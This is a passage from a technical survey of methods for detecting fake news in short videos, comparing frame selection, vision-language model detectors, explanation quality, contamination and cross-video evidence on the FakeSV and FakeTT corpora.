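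FakingRecipe combines the modules by multiplying each class's selection score by the hyperbolic tangent of its editing score, a value between −1 and 1. For example, if the selection scores are 2.0 for fake and 1.5 for real, and the editing scores are 0.2 and 1.0, the products are 0.39 and 1.14, so the editing scores change the prediction from fake to real. Each module also has its own training loss, and the editing module's loss has 20 times the weight of the selection module's.

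Bu and colleagues gave every detector only the content of each post, without comments or account data, and split the corpora by date. FakingRecipe beat SV-FEND by 4.5 points on FakeSV and 2.0 on FakeTT. They then removed its parts in turn:

| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Full FakingRecipe | 85.35 | 79.15 |
| Selection module only | 83.94 | 77.92 |
| Editing module only | 82.47 | 71.24 |
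| Without sentiment | 83.58 | 76.92 |
| Without the comparison of text and pictures | 84.31 | 74.91 |
| Without text layout | 84.87 | 78.76 |
| Without timing | 84.14 | 78.59 |

The editing module alone reached 82.5% accuracy on FakeSV, but this result does not reflect only editing style, because the module's timing part also encodes the words and pictures in each segment. The layout part is closest to pure style, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 points on FakeSV and 0.4 on FakeTT. Bu and colleagues also added the editing module to TikTec, which raised TikTec's accuracy on FakeSV from 73.4% to 84.0%. Most of the combined accuracy probably comes from the editing module, since it scores nearly as high without TikTec.

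Two cases from FakeSV show how the modules complement each other. In one, the editing module classified a polished fake as real, but the selection module detected emotional wording in the title ("what a heinous act"), and the final verdict was correct. In the other, the wording was neutral, but the editing module flagged the sparse pictures and plain text.

In both cases FakingRecipe reached the right answer without evidence about the story. Sparse pictures and plain text are also typical of a bystander who films a real accident and posts it in a hurry. FakeSV leaves out true stories that only bystanders reported, so amateur style is likely to predict falsehood better there than on Douyin. A forger can also avoid the amateur look by using a better template.

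### Choosing which frames to analyse

FakingRecipe and MAGIC3 both analyse only a sample of frames, since analysing every frame would be slow and mostly redundant. An average FakeSV video lasts 40 seconds and has about eight shots, and the decisive detail may be visible in only one of them. Keeping the frames most similar to the title can discard those that would expose a fake, because frames that match a false title support it.

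CEVA therefore selects two groups of frames before any fusion takes place:

1. It compares neighbouring frames and marks a cut where the change exceeds the video's average by more than 1.5 standard deviations.
2. It takes up to 32 candidate frames, with more from long or fast-changing shots.
3. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, writes a claim, a summary and a detailed description from the post itself, without seeing the label or any fact-check. Together with the title and the on-screen text, this makes five texts.
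4. An embedding model measures how similar each frame is to each of the five texts.
5. CEVA calculates two scores for each frame and keeps six frames for each score.

Let $t$ be a frame's similarity to the title, $m$ its highest similarity to any of the five texts, and $s$ the standard deviation of the five similarities. CEVA rescales each to run from 0 to 1 within the video and calculates

$$\text{alignment}=t+m+(1-s),$$

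$$\text{context}=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } t \text{ is at or above the video's median}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A frame with $t=0.9$, $m=0.9$ and $s=0.1$ scores 2.7 out of 3 for alignment and 0.1 for context. A frame with $t=0.6$, $m=0.7$ and $s=0.8$ scores 1.5 for alignment and 0.8 for context, if 0.6 is at or above the median. The second frame fits some of the texts much better than others, so it may show something the title leaves out. The median rule excludes frames unrelated to the story, but it also excludes a revealing detail if the shot around it looks nothing like the title.

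CEVA then generates descriptions of the selected frames. A cross-attention layer uses the text as the query over all 12 frames, so context frames can still influence the verdict.

The *CEVA* paper tests the selection rule on FakeSV while keeping the candidate frames, the written descriptions and the rest of the detector fixed. The last two columns give the share of each class that the detector labelled correctly.

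| How the detector chose 12 of 32 frames | Accuracy (%) | Fakes (%) | Real videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEVA's two groups | 87.98 | 87.74 | 88.20 |
| Evenly spaced | 87.37 | 84.28 | 90.27 |
| Most similar to the title | 86.45 | 80.50 | 92.04 |
| Most varied similarity to the five texts | 85.24 | 81.13 | 89.09 |
| Random | 84.02 | 81.68 | 86.27 |
| Most visually diverse | 83.26 | 82.08 | 84.37 |
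| Least similar to the title | 82.95 | 80.19 | 85.55 |

CEVA's rule beats even spacing by 0.6 points. The percentages for both rules fit a test set of 318 fakes and 339 real videos, so the difference is four videos out of 657. CEVA's rule caught 11 more fakes but wrongly flagged seven more real videos. The comparison used a single training run, and another run could easily reverse the result.

With frames chosen for their similarity to the title, the detector caught 256 of the 318 fakes, 12 fewer than with evenly spaced frames, and recognised six more real videos. Showing a detector the frames that best match the claim makes it more likely to accept the claim, as CEVA's designers suspected.

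The written descriptions contribute more than the choice of frames. Adding descriptions of the selected frames raised accuracy by 2.4 points when the frames were evenly spaced and by 2.3 points when CEVA's rule selected them. Removing the general summary and detailed description lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Removing both frame selection and the frame descriptions lowered it by 3.1 points, mostly because of the missing text.

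A second experiment tested older detectors on CEVA's frames. SV-FEND improved from 80.29% to 84.08% on FakeSV, and FakingRecipe from 79.53% to 81.61% on FakeTT. The gain for SV-FEND is surprisingly large, because removing all its frames and motion clips had lowered its score by only 1.3 points in the test by Qi and colleagues. Giving SV-FEND evenly spaced frames from the same candidates would show how much of the gain is due to the selection rule.

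The paper also tests whether a contrastive loss that matches each video's text with its own pictures harms detection when applied to fakes, since it could pull a false title towards its footage. Accuracy on FakeSV was 84.78% without this loss, 85.69% with it on real videos only, and 87.98% with it on all videos. The last version also caught the most fakes, so the expected harm did not appear in this test.

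### Keyframes where the content changes

Another method, NVKE, selects frames where the video changes instead of comparing frames with a claim. It comes from *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* and supplies frames to CEI, a system that also searches the web. NVKE encodes each frame and its on-screen text with CLIP, then averages the picture similarity and text similarity for each pair of neighbouring frames. It keeps the frames on either side of the biggest jumps in this average, starting with the largest, until it has eight.

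Suppose a five-frame clip has a cut between the third and fourth frames, and the similarities between consecutive frames are 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95. The jumps between successive similarities are 0, 0.55 and 0.55, and NVKE keeps frames 2 to 5. Including on-screen text helps when the picture barely changes but the caption does, as in an accident report that opens and closes on the same scene. But if every frame differs from the one before by the same amount, the jumps are all zero, and a limitation noted in the paper is that NVKE may miss evidence that develops gradually.

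Removing NVKE from the full system lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on FakeSV and 2.7 on FakeTT. These drops are much larger than the gain from CEVA's selection rule over evenly spaced frames, but the two experiments used different detectors and splits. The NVKE paper also compares its full system with a simpler web-searching system that uses a conventional keyframe method. The 8.5-point gap on FakeSV cannot be attributed to the choice of frames, because the systems differ in many other ways.

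The case for NVKE rests partly on a pilot study in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each FakeSV video for four frame-selection problems. The model received one frame per second, along with the video's text and true label, and found at least one problem in 93.4% of the videos. Five runs gave nearly the same figure, but this consistency doesn't show that the model's judgments were correct.

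The 93.4% figure overstates how hard it is to choose frames. In 62.6% of the videos, the only problem was that many frames were static or repeated, so most sampling methods would return similar pictures. About 31% had a different problem, such as key evidence that appears in only a few frames.

Showing the model the label also weakens the comparison between fake and real videos. The model marked redundancy in 82.7% of fakes and 50.8% of real videos, and seeing the label may have influenced these results. The instructions define sparse evidence as evidence "that the news video is a fake news video" in only a few frames. Real videos cannot contain such evidence, but the model assigned this problem to 25.1% of them.

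### The West Lake drill and the explosion

CEVA's best example resembles the West Lake video that SV-FEND misclassified, in which a police drill passed for an emergency. CEVA correctly classified a post titled "Armed police officers outsmart and subdue a criminal! Bravo!", and the paper identifies the footage as a drill near Broken Bridge at West Lake.

The two posts are probably about the same drill. Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check viral messages, has an entry on a message about a sudden hostage-taking beside the same bridge. According to the reply, which cites a fact-check from November 2020, the local police were holding a drill. That date is within the period FakeSV covers. Qi and colleagues identify the place only as West Lake, so the match is not certain.

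The video CEVA analysed has 14 shots. Two frames of the arrest had alignment scores of 2.76 and 2.63, close to the maximum of 3. Two other frames, which show someone filming at close range and barriers holding back onlookers, had context scores of 0.78 and 0.81 out of 1. With the arrest frames alone, CEVA estimated a 0.39 probability that the video was fake and would have labelled it real. Adding the context frames and the written descriptions of the selected frames raised the probability to 0.84.

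The example does not show whether the frames or the descriptions changed the verdict, because CEVA added both at once. The clues are also inconclusive, since police put up barriers at real emergencies too. They suggest an organised event, so a person who saw them might look for an announcement of a drill.

In the explosion video, someone had replaced one name in the story, and CEVA estimated the probability of a fake at only 0.27. The clip is a single shot of an explosion and fits the title throughout. CEVA still selected six frames for its context group, as it always does, but neither those frames nor anything else in the post could have revealed that the name was false.

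### Why agreement is not truth

Comparing a post's signals can show only whether they agree with each other. A clip of an explosion fits both "explosion in Brussels" and "explosion in Moscow" unless something in the frame identifies the city. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that detectors like theirs may miss false stories whose text, pictures and sound all fit together, and that detecting such stories usually requires outside knowledge.

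The pictures in a fake often match the story poorly because forgers used to be limited to existing footage. Luo and colleagues argue that text-to-video generators remove this limit, since a forger can describe the false event and get footage made to fit it. A detector that searches for mismatches would then find none.

Conflict between a video's signals does not prove that it is false, either. A true report may use archive footage, or a presenter may describe an event that nobody filmed. In the group of videos that Tian and colleagues rated least consistent, 7% of those from FakeSV and 17% of those from FakeTT were real.

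### Trained detectors compared

The *CEVA* paper compares its detector with eight others on FakeSV and FakeTT. These include D²et, a 2026 network that removes noise from its inputs, and ExMRD (2025), which trains a detector on the reasoning of a large vision-language model. ViT, an image network, receives only frames, and BERT receives only the title. In the same comparison, general-purpose vision-language models that were not trained on the task scored 54% to 66% on FakeSV.

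The paper describes splitting both corpora by event, with about four fifths for training, but several rows of results appear to come from a different split. The scores for TikTec and FANVM match, to two decimal places, those that Bu and colleagues published for their split by date. On FakeSV, the accuracies of FakingRecipe, D²et and ExMRD correspond to whole numbers of correctly classified videos if the test set has 542 videos, as in that split by date, but not if it has 657, as in CEVA's.

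CEVA's lead over ExMRD, 1.1 points on FakeSV and 2.4 on FakeTT, may therefore be based on results from different videos. That difference does not necessarily favour CEVA, since SV-FEND scored slightly higher on the split by date in Qi and colleagues' tests. The better performance of detectors from 2024 onwards over earlier ones is a more dependable finding than the order of the top three.

| Detector | What it relies on | FakeSV accuracy (%) | FakeSV macro-F1 | FakeTT accuracy (%) | FakeTT macro-F1 |
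|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Title only | 76.89 | 76.83 | 71.24 | 69.31 |
| ViT | Frames only | 71.22 | 71.04 | 65.55 | 64.39 |
| TikTec | Captions that guide the analysis of frames | 73.43 | 73.26 | 66.22 | 65.08 |
| FANVM | Features that do not depend on topic | 79.52 | 78.81 | 71.57 | 70.21 |
| SV-FEND | Cross-attention between signals | 80.29 | 80.03 | 77.62 | 77.54 |
| FakingRecipe | Choice and editing of material | 84.69 | 84.30 | 79.53 | 77.42 |
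| D²et | Removal of noise | 85.79 | 85.39 | 83.95 | 82.31 |
| ExMRD | Reasoning from a large model | 86.90 | 86.52 | 84.28 | 83.13 |
| CEVA | Frames grouped by role | 87.98 | 87.96 | 86.67 | 85.58 |

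## Large vision-language models as detectors

Large vision-language models have some of the outside knowledge needed to catch a false story whose text, pictures and sound all agree, because developers pretrain them on text and pictures from much of the public web. Researchers have asked these models directly for a verdict, had them write notes for a small trained classifier, and trained them further to act as the detector.

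### Asking for a verdict without training

In a zero-shot test, a model receives a title, some frames and an instruction, but no labelled examples. *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026) prompts the model to act as a neutral fact-checking assistant and answer 1 if the video is probably misinformation and 0 otherwise. The prompt lists offensive content as one reason to answer 1, so a true but offensive video would count as misinformation. In a longer version, the model is told to describe the visible objects, give a verdict, and then check that verdict against the pictures and common sense.

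The *CEVA* paper reports that GPT-4o-mini has an accuracy of 66.4% on FakeSV and 57.9% on FakeTT, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 55.6% and 54.9%. These figures match earlier results from *Following Clues, Approaching the Truth* (2025), the paper on the ExMRD detector, for GPT-4o-mini and from Zhang and colleagues (2025) for Qwen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *FakeSV-VLM*, and *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), the paper on CEI, report results for more models. All of these tests use the most recent 15% of each corpus.

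| Model and release year | Tested in | FakeSV accuracy (%) | FakeTT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | – | 56.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | ExMRD paper, 2025 | 66.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | CEI paper, 2026 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | CEI paper, 2026 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | CEI paper, 2026 | 69.7 | 72.2 |
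| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 70.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, 2025 | CEI paper, 2026 | 56.6 | 67.4 |

The top row follows from the number of fake and real videos in each test set. FakeSV's has 304 fake and 238 real videos, and FakeTT's has 99 fake and 200 real. On FakeTT, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 beat always answering "real" by more than a point. DeepSeek-V3 did best on FakeTT, although it takes only text.

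The low scores on FakeTT come largely from false alarms. Judging by its precision and recall in the ExMRD paper, GPT-4o-mini caught 80 of the 99 fakes but flagged 107 of the 200 real videos. GPT-4.1-mini caught 90 fakes and flagged 143 real videos. Labelled training videos would have shown these models where the annotators drew the line between real and fake, and the typical style of each class. The trained detectors' lead therefore reflects familiarity with the corpus as well as skill at checking news.

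Scores also depend on the set-up. In the CEI paper, accuracy counts only definite answers, which inflates the score of a model that often declines to decide. More elaborate instructions do not reliably help. One part of CEI tells GPT-4o to act as an experienced fake-news expert and check consistency, signs of editing, logic and the uploader's intent. Based on the published counts, this checker scores 69.6% on FakeSV, above the plain prompt, but 60.9% on FakeTT, well below it.

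Zhang and colleagues also list GPT-4o, but their four FakeTT figures for it are the same as the ExMRD paper's figures for GPT-4o-mini, under different column headings. This is probably a copying error, so the table omits the GPT-4o row.

All the models in the table were released before 2026. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so a current model could score higher.

### ExMRD: a large model that advises a small one

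GPT-4o-mini never gives a verdict in ExMRD. It writes notes on each video, and a much smaller model learns to classify the video from them:

1. A program collects the title, description, on-screen text and speech transcript, and samples frames at even intervals.
2. In the "refining" step, one prompt asks GPT-4o-mini to reconstruct the content from the text and correct recognition errors. Another shows it grids of consecutive frames and asks for a caption that ignores on-screen text and opinion.
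3. In the "retrieving" step, GPT-4o-mini writes background knowledge about the subject. Despite the name, this step involves no search, and everything comes from what the model learned in pretraining.
4. In the "reasoning" step, it compares the content with the background and points out weak spots in the argument. The prompts for steps 3 and 4 both tell it not to judge whether the video is true.
5. BERT reads all these notes, and ViT encodes the frames. A two-layer network joins the two averaged embeddings and gives the verdict. Training changes the last eight of BERT's twelve layers and leaves GPT-4o-mini as it was.

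For a video that suggests injecting disinfectant to treat COVID-19, the refined text describes the speaker's proposal. The background notes explain that disinfectants clean surfaces and that COVID-19 infects the respiratory system. The reasoning ends with the conclusion that an injection would cause severe harm. BERT's input therefore includes medical knowledge that the post lacked.

This division of labour makes sense because GPT-4o-mini's classifications are unreliable, while fine-tuning BERT takes little compute. With the data split by date, ExMRD beat FakingRecipe by 2.2 points on FakeSV, 4.7 on FakeTT and 5.9 on FVC. Both detectors did far better than GPT-4o-mini alone.

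The ablation in *Following Clues, Approaching the Truth* shows what each kind of note contributed:

| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT | FVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ExMRD | 86.90 | 84.28 | 96.82 |
| Original content in place of refined content | 82.10 | 83.28 | 94.25 |
| Without background knowledge | 85.05 | 81.61 | 93.34 |
| Without reasoning | 85.05 | 79.60 | 95.31 |
| Original content only, no notes | 80.07 | 80.60 | 93.65 |

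Together, the notes add 3 to 7 points. On FakeSV, most of the gain comes from refining, which mainly tidies up messy text and describes the pictures. On FakeTT, reasoning matters most, and the detector got 14 fewer of the 299 videos right without it. However, the detector without reasoning also got three fewer right than the one with no notes at all. A difference that small can easily be chance, and it suggests that the ranking of the steps isn't stable.

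### FakeSV-VLM: training the large model itself

Wang and colleagues skip the separate classifier and train a vision-language model to output "real" or "fake". They start from InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid adjusting all of them. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

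$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Wang and colleagues set $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 32. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The model receives eight frames, the video's description and the name of the news event. The event name may make the task easier because it can contain the debunked claim word for word, as in FakeTT's "Pfizer CEO Said COVID-19 Vaccines Contain Microchips". Moderators looking at a new upload don't have an event name.

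The paper adds two modules. One inserts 32 trainable embeddings, called artifact tokens, which pass through the early layers with the text and frames and collect signs of manipulation. The other uses a gate to send each token first to one of two small "expert" networks, for real and fake, and then to one of four, for nothing fake, only the text fake, only the video fake, or both fake. Wang and colleagues train all of these with the real-or-fake label because the corpora do not record which part of a post is false, so nothing forces the four experts to specialise in the categories they are named for.

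FakeSV-VLM's other module is a contrastive loss that treats the text and frames of a real video as a matching pair and those of a fake as a mismatch. But CEVA did best when its contrastive loss treated the text and frames of fakes as matching too. These results don't settle which approach is better, since adding the loss to FakeSV-VLM led it to classify only one more video correctly on FakeSV and two more on FakeTT.

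| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 without training | 64.39 | 46.82 |
| With LoRA training only | 88.38 | 86.62 |
| Full FakeSV-VLM | 90.22 | 89.30 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, 24 points on FakeSV and 40 on FakeTT. The added modules contribute 1.8 points (ten videos) on FakeSV and 2.7 points (eight videos) on FakeTT. Even without them, the fine-tuned model beat ExMRD on both corpora. It was trained on about 2,500 videos for FakeSV and 1,400 for FakeTT, so a pretrained model needs few examples to learn these corpora's definition of fake. The scores do not measure how much of that learning would carry over to new stories.

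### Fact-R1: training the model to reason

FakeSV-VLM outputs only a label. Zhang and colleagues trained Fact-R1 to write out its reasoning before the verdict. They started from Qwen2.5-VL and trained it in three stages, using FakeVV, their corpus of news videos with one name changed in the title.

The first stage used about 85,000 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, received a title, a transcript and a written caption of the video, and reasoned to a verdict. The team kept an example only if the verdict was correct and the reasoning identified the altered name. GPT-4o had written the captions using the original title and the names of people and places, so a caption could contain the name that the forged title had replaced. A model trained on such examples may learn to state confidently who appears in a video when the frames alone don't show it.

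The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used 5,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer chosen by people and a worse one from the model. The worse answers contained errors such as invented details or a wrongly identified name. The loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\beta r_{+}}}{e^{\beta r_{+}}+e^{\beta r_{-}}}.$$

Here $r_{+}$ is for the preferred answer and $r_{-}$ is for the other. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of producing that answer and the probability that a frozen copy of the model produces it. Before training, both are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops to 0.13 when $r_{+}$ rises to 1 and $r_{-}$ falls to −1.

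The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It used 15,000 new news samples and 5,000 practice tasks in reading on-screen text and describing videos. For each input, the model wrote five answers, and a fixed formula scored them:

| Part of the reward | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 0.7 | 0.8 |
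| Reasoning and answer in the required format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Words such as "First", "However" or "In conclusion" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Altered name correctly identified | 0.1 | – |

A program can check the verdict, format and words directly, while a second language model checks the name. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the other four:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

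Suppose five answers about a fake video all have the right format and contain the listed words. One has the correct verdict and name and scores 1.0. Two have the correct verdict but the wrong name and score 0.9. Two have the wrong verdict and score 0.2. The mean is 0.64, and the advantages are 1.00, 0.72 and −1.22. Training makes the first three answers more likely, including the two with the wrong name. Containing "However" also adds as much to an answer's score as identifying the false name.

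Fact-R1 scored 81.2% on FakeVV, 75.6% on FakeSV and 74.4% on FakeTT. FakingRecipe, the best trained detector in the same comparison, scored 72.1%, 69.5% and 71.0%. FakingRecipe reaches about 85% on FakeSV elsewhere, so something in this set-up lowered its score. One possible cause is that Zhang and colleagues translated FakeSV's titles into English. Another is the training data, which they describe once as FakeVV alone and once as all three corpora pooled. FakeVV supplied most of the examples either way. Fact-R1's lead on FakeVV is therefore more informative than its leads on the other two, because both detectors had trained on the kind of fake in that test.

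In the ablations, removing the worked examples lowered accuracy most. On FakeVV, accuracy fell to 66.8% without them, to 80.4% without preference training and to 79.8% without reinforcement learning. However, the row for a version without audio has the same four figures as the row without worked examples. One of the two is probably a copying error, so even the largest effect is uncertain.

The reward ablations are also hard to interpret. Accuracy on FakeVV was 78.6% without the reward for words like "However" and 75.5% without the captioning task. Both are lower than the score with no reinforcement learning, which implies that this stage can lower accuracy if one component is missing, or that results vary considerably from run to run.

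### How good the explanations are

Researchers usually test generated explanations with G-Eval, in which a large language model rates a text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as informativeness, soundness, persuasiveness, readability and fluency. On FakeTT, CEI's explanations averaged between 4.70 and 4.96 on these five qualities, and ExMRD's between 4.62 and 4.92. GPT-4o rated the explanations and had also written CEI's. None of the five ratings compares the explanation with a fact-check or tests whether it led to the verdict, a limitation that the CEI paper acknowledges.

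In CEI, the explanation can contradict the verdict. One GPT-4o checker analyses the post, and another searches the web for evidence. A small trained model makes the decision, but the two checkers' reasoning serves as the explanation. In the published counts, the small model overruled both checkers in 104 of 542 FakeSV videos and 62 of 299 FakeTT videos, about a fifth of each. It was right in 70 and 51 of these cases, respectively, so overruling the checkers improved accuracy. In those cases, however, users got a correct label with two arguments for the opposite one.

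A fluent explanation can also support a wrong verdict. The two checkers and the small model were all wrong on 13 FakeSV videos and 16 FakeTT videos. In the two error cases described in the CEI paper, both checkers argued that a real video was fake. A likely cause, described in *FactGuard* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is that a model invents visual or textual evidence that is not in the post, treats it as fact and reaches a confident but wrong conclusion.

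Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, in which GPT-4o-mini checks whether the reasoning identifies the name that the forger changed, which is recorded in FakeVV. Fact-R1 did better than the other models on this test, but it explained altered events and organisations less well than altered people or places. The team scored only fakes that the model had correctly flagged, and Li and colleagues also rated reasoning only where the verdict was right. Both tests therefore exclude explanations of wrong verdicts, which are the most likely to mislead a moderator.

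Chen and colleagues used G-Eval to compare FakeVE's human-written explanations with those of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. Both models were given each video's title, frames, transcript and correct label. The human explanations scored higher for every type of fake. For fakes with a synthetic voice-over or an absurd claim, the models scored between 3 and 4. Their explanations were often less specific about what the footage really showed. Because the models were told that each video was fake, the test measures how well they can justify a given verdict and doesn't show whether they would justify a false accusation just as readily.

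### What the models may already have read

Another problem with testing pretrained models is contamination, which means the answers to a test may be in the training data. FakeSV's videos date from 2017 to 2022, and published articles had debunked all of its fakes. GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so it may include many of those articles. Splitting FakeSV by date does not help, because even its newest videos are older than that cutoff.

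He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured contamination on written claims from fact-checking sites, though not on FakeSV. They had a model write a fact-check of a claim from memory, then extracted pieces of evidence from its text and from the professional fact-check. Their score pairs the pieces off to give the highest total similarity:

$$s=\frac{1}{|E|}\max_X\sum_{i,j} f(\tilde e_i,e_j)\,X_{ij}.$$

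$E$ is the set of evidence items in the professional article, $f$ measures the similarity between a generated item $\tilde e_i$ and a professional one $e_j$, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the two are paired and 0 otherwise. If a professional article has four items and the best matches score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, then $s$ is the mean, 0.65. He and colleagues flag a claim as potentially contaminated when $s$ is at least 0.6 for the two measures based on embeddings. The threshold is lower for a third measure, which is based on matching words.

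The test covered six models and 901 claims published between October and December 2025. For GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, 17.1% of the claims still exceeded the threshold on all three measures. The figure for Qwen3.5 was 29.3%, the highest of the six, but Alibaba has not published a cut-off date for the model, so its training data may include some of the articles. A new claim can also rest on old facts. One claim from December 2025 said that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, and the BBC had covered that story in 2022.

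He and colleagues then let each model search the web and label the claims as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. All six models had a higher macro-F1 on the flagged claims than on the rest, by 2.2 to 11.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. This gap may overstate the effect of memory, because claims about well-documented facts are also easier to check by searching. On 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro-F1, at 55.9%.

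The evidence that FakeSV is contaminated is indirect. Its stories are years older than the 2025 claims, so their debunkings are more likely to be in the training data. However, the models in the zero-shot table reached at most 70% on it, so anything they had memorised was of limited use. Many of the rumours circulated only in Chinese, and a model must also connect a vague video title with the right article.

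Contamination could affect trained systems too. ExMRD's background notes come entirely from GPT-4o-mini's memory, and removing them lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on FakeSV and 2.7 on FakeTT. The other notes may also draw on that memory, so its total contribution could be larger. Larger and newer models have probably memorised more. If a 2026 model scored 90% on FakeSV without training, we could not tell from the score alone whether it had judged the videos or remembered the debunkings. Remembered debunkings help with old hoaxes that resurface, but not with stories that nobody has checked yet.

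## Checking a video against other videos and the web

Some fakes can be exposed only with evidence from other videos or the web. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, describe a video that originally showed the successful restoration of a leather sofa. An editor moved the finished sofa to the start, ended on the stripped leather, and added subtitles that blamed a cleaning product for ruining a good sofa. In another example, an editor joined footage of the Tokyo and Paris Olympic road races so that the two winners seem to chase each other in one race. Every shot is authentic and the subtitles fit the pictures, so a checker needs the original videos to find the falsehood.

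### Finding copies of the footage

Near-duplicate search compares a video's frames with an index of earlier videos and returns the closest matches. The program usually compares embeddings instead of pixels, so it can recognise a copy after recompression or light editing. For example, people shared a clip as footage of the 2016 Brussels airport bombing. A match with a 2011 upload from Moscow would prove that the clip was filmed before the attack. The method fails if the index has no earlier copy.

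A match shows where footage comes from, but the original's label does not always fit a copy. In the Fake Video Corpus, 17% of the copies of fakes did not repeat the false claim, so a detector also has to check the copy's own title and speech.

Platforms can index their own uploads, but outsiders depend on public search engines. Yu and colleagues tested Google Lens, which searches the web for similar images, on 16 frames from each edited video. They collected ten results per frame, up to 160 web addresses per video, and found the original for 26% of the videos. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, found the original for 60% by writing text queries for YouTube and looking at no more than six results. Yu and colleagues think that search engines index cover images and thumbnails but few frames from inside a video, whereas a text query can match the names and places in a title. This method depends on good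 queries, however. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro found only 32% of the originals this way, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL found 23%.

### Linking videos about the same event

Other videos about the same event can also help a detector judge a video. NEED, a 2023 add-on for existing detectors, links the videos of each event in a graph and uses debunking videos as outside evidence. *Mining the Social Fabric* reports that NEED raised SV-FEND's accuracy on FakeSV by 5.3 points when the data were split by event and by 8.6 points when they were split by date.

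Taking a majority vote across videos about the same event can correct some of a detector's mistakes. If a detector is right about each of three fake videos 79% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 89% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because videos about one story share wording and footage, so a detector tends to make the same mistake on all of them. Voting can also mislabel a true report about an event that attracted mostly fakes. FakeSV contains few such cases because most of its events lean heavily towards one label.

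DugFND, the detector in *Mining the Social Fabric*, links accounts as well as videos and events:

1. An existing detector such as SV-FEND, which the team trains first, supplies an embedding for each video.
2. The graph has a node for every video, uploader and event. The small language model that encodes account profiles also encodes a short description of each event, such as "sleeper coach falling off bridge with casualties".
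3. Links connect each video to its uploader, its event and the other videos about that event. They also connect uploaders to groups of similar accounts, and events to other events with similar descriptions. Only the most similar 2% of event pairs get a link.
4. Each node then updates its embedding from its neighbours, four times in a row.
5. In training, the network first learns to reconstruct the embeddings of a random 30% of nodes, which the team has hidden, and then learns the real-or-fake labels.

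The update in step 4 is a form of attention:

$$x_i' = \sum_{r}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}^{r}\,\Theta_r\,[x_j;t_{ij}].$$

Here $x_j$ is the embedding of neighbour $j$, $t_{ij}$ encodes the number of days between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}^{r}$ is the attention weight. Each kind of link $r$ has its own learned matrix $\Theta_r$, so the model can process information from a video's uploader differently from information about its event.

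The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Detector and test | Alone | With NEED | With DugFND |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-FEND, FakeSV by event | 79.3 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| SV-FEND, FakeSV by date | 81.1 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| BERT, FakeSV by event | 77.3 | – | 82.9 |
| BERT, FakeSV by date | 80.8 | – | 87.1 |
| FANVM, FakeSV by event | 75.5 | – | 82.4 |
| FANVM, FakeSV by date | 82.7 | – | 86.2 |
| SV-FEND, FakeTT by date | 78.3 | – | 84.6 |

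DugFND did slightly better than NEED without any debunking videos, so links between ordinary videos may account for much of NEED's gain too. Removing both the links among videos of the same event and the links between similar events lowered DugFND's score by 2.4 points in the test by event. SV-FEND and BERT gained more in the test by date, probably because a test video there can have links to training videos about the same story.

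These gains depend on knowing which videos cover the same event. FakeSV comes with event descriptions, but a platform would have to group new uploads itself, and the first video about an event has no others to be compared with. *Mining the Social Fabric* reports that DugFND still beat SV-FEND with only a quarter of each event's videos. However, in the first hours a moderator may see far fewer than a quarter of the videos an event will eventually attract.

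NEED's debunking videos arrive later still. In most of the FakeSV events that have them, no fake went up after the first one.

### Searching for related videos from the past

RASR, by Li and colleagues, doesn't need event descriptions. It searches a store of past videos for similar claims, since organised campaigns often tell the same story in different posts:

1. A cross-attention layer uses the text to pick out relevant pictures and sound, then condenses the result into 512 numbers that should represent the video's main claim.
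2. RASR compares these numbers with those of the stored videos in three ways, which emphasise pictures, text and sound, and adds up the weighted similarities.
3. It retrieves the four most similar videos on the same broad topic, such as health or politics, and four from other topics.
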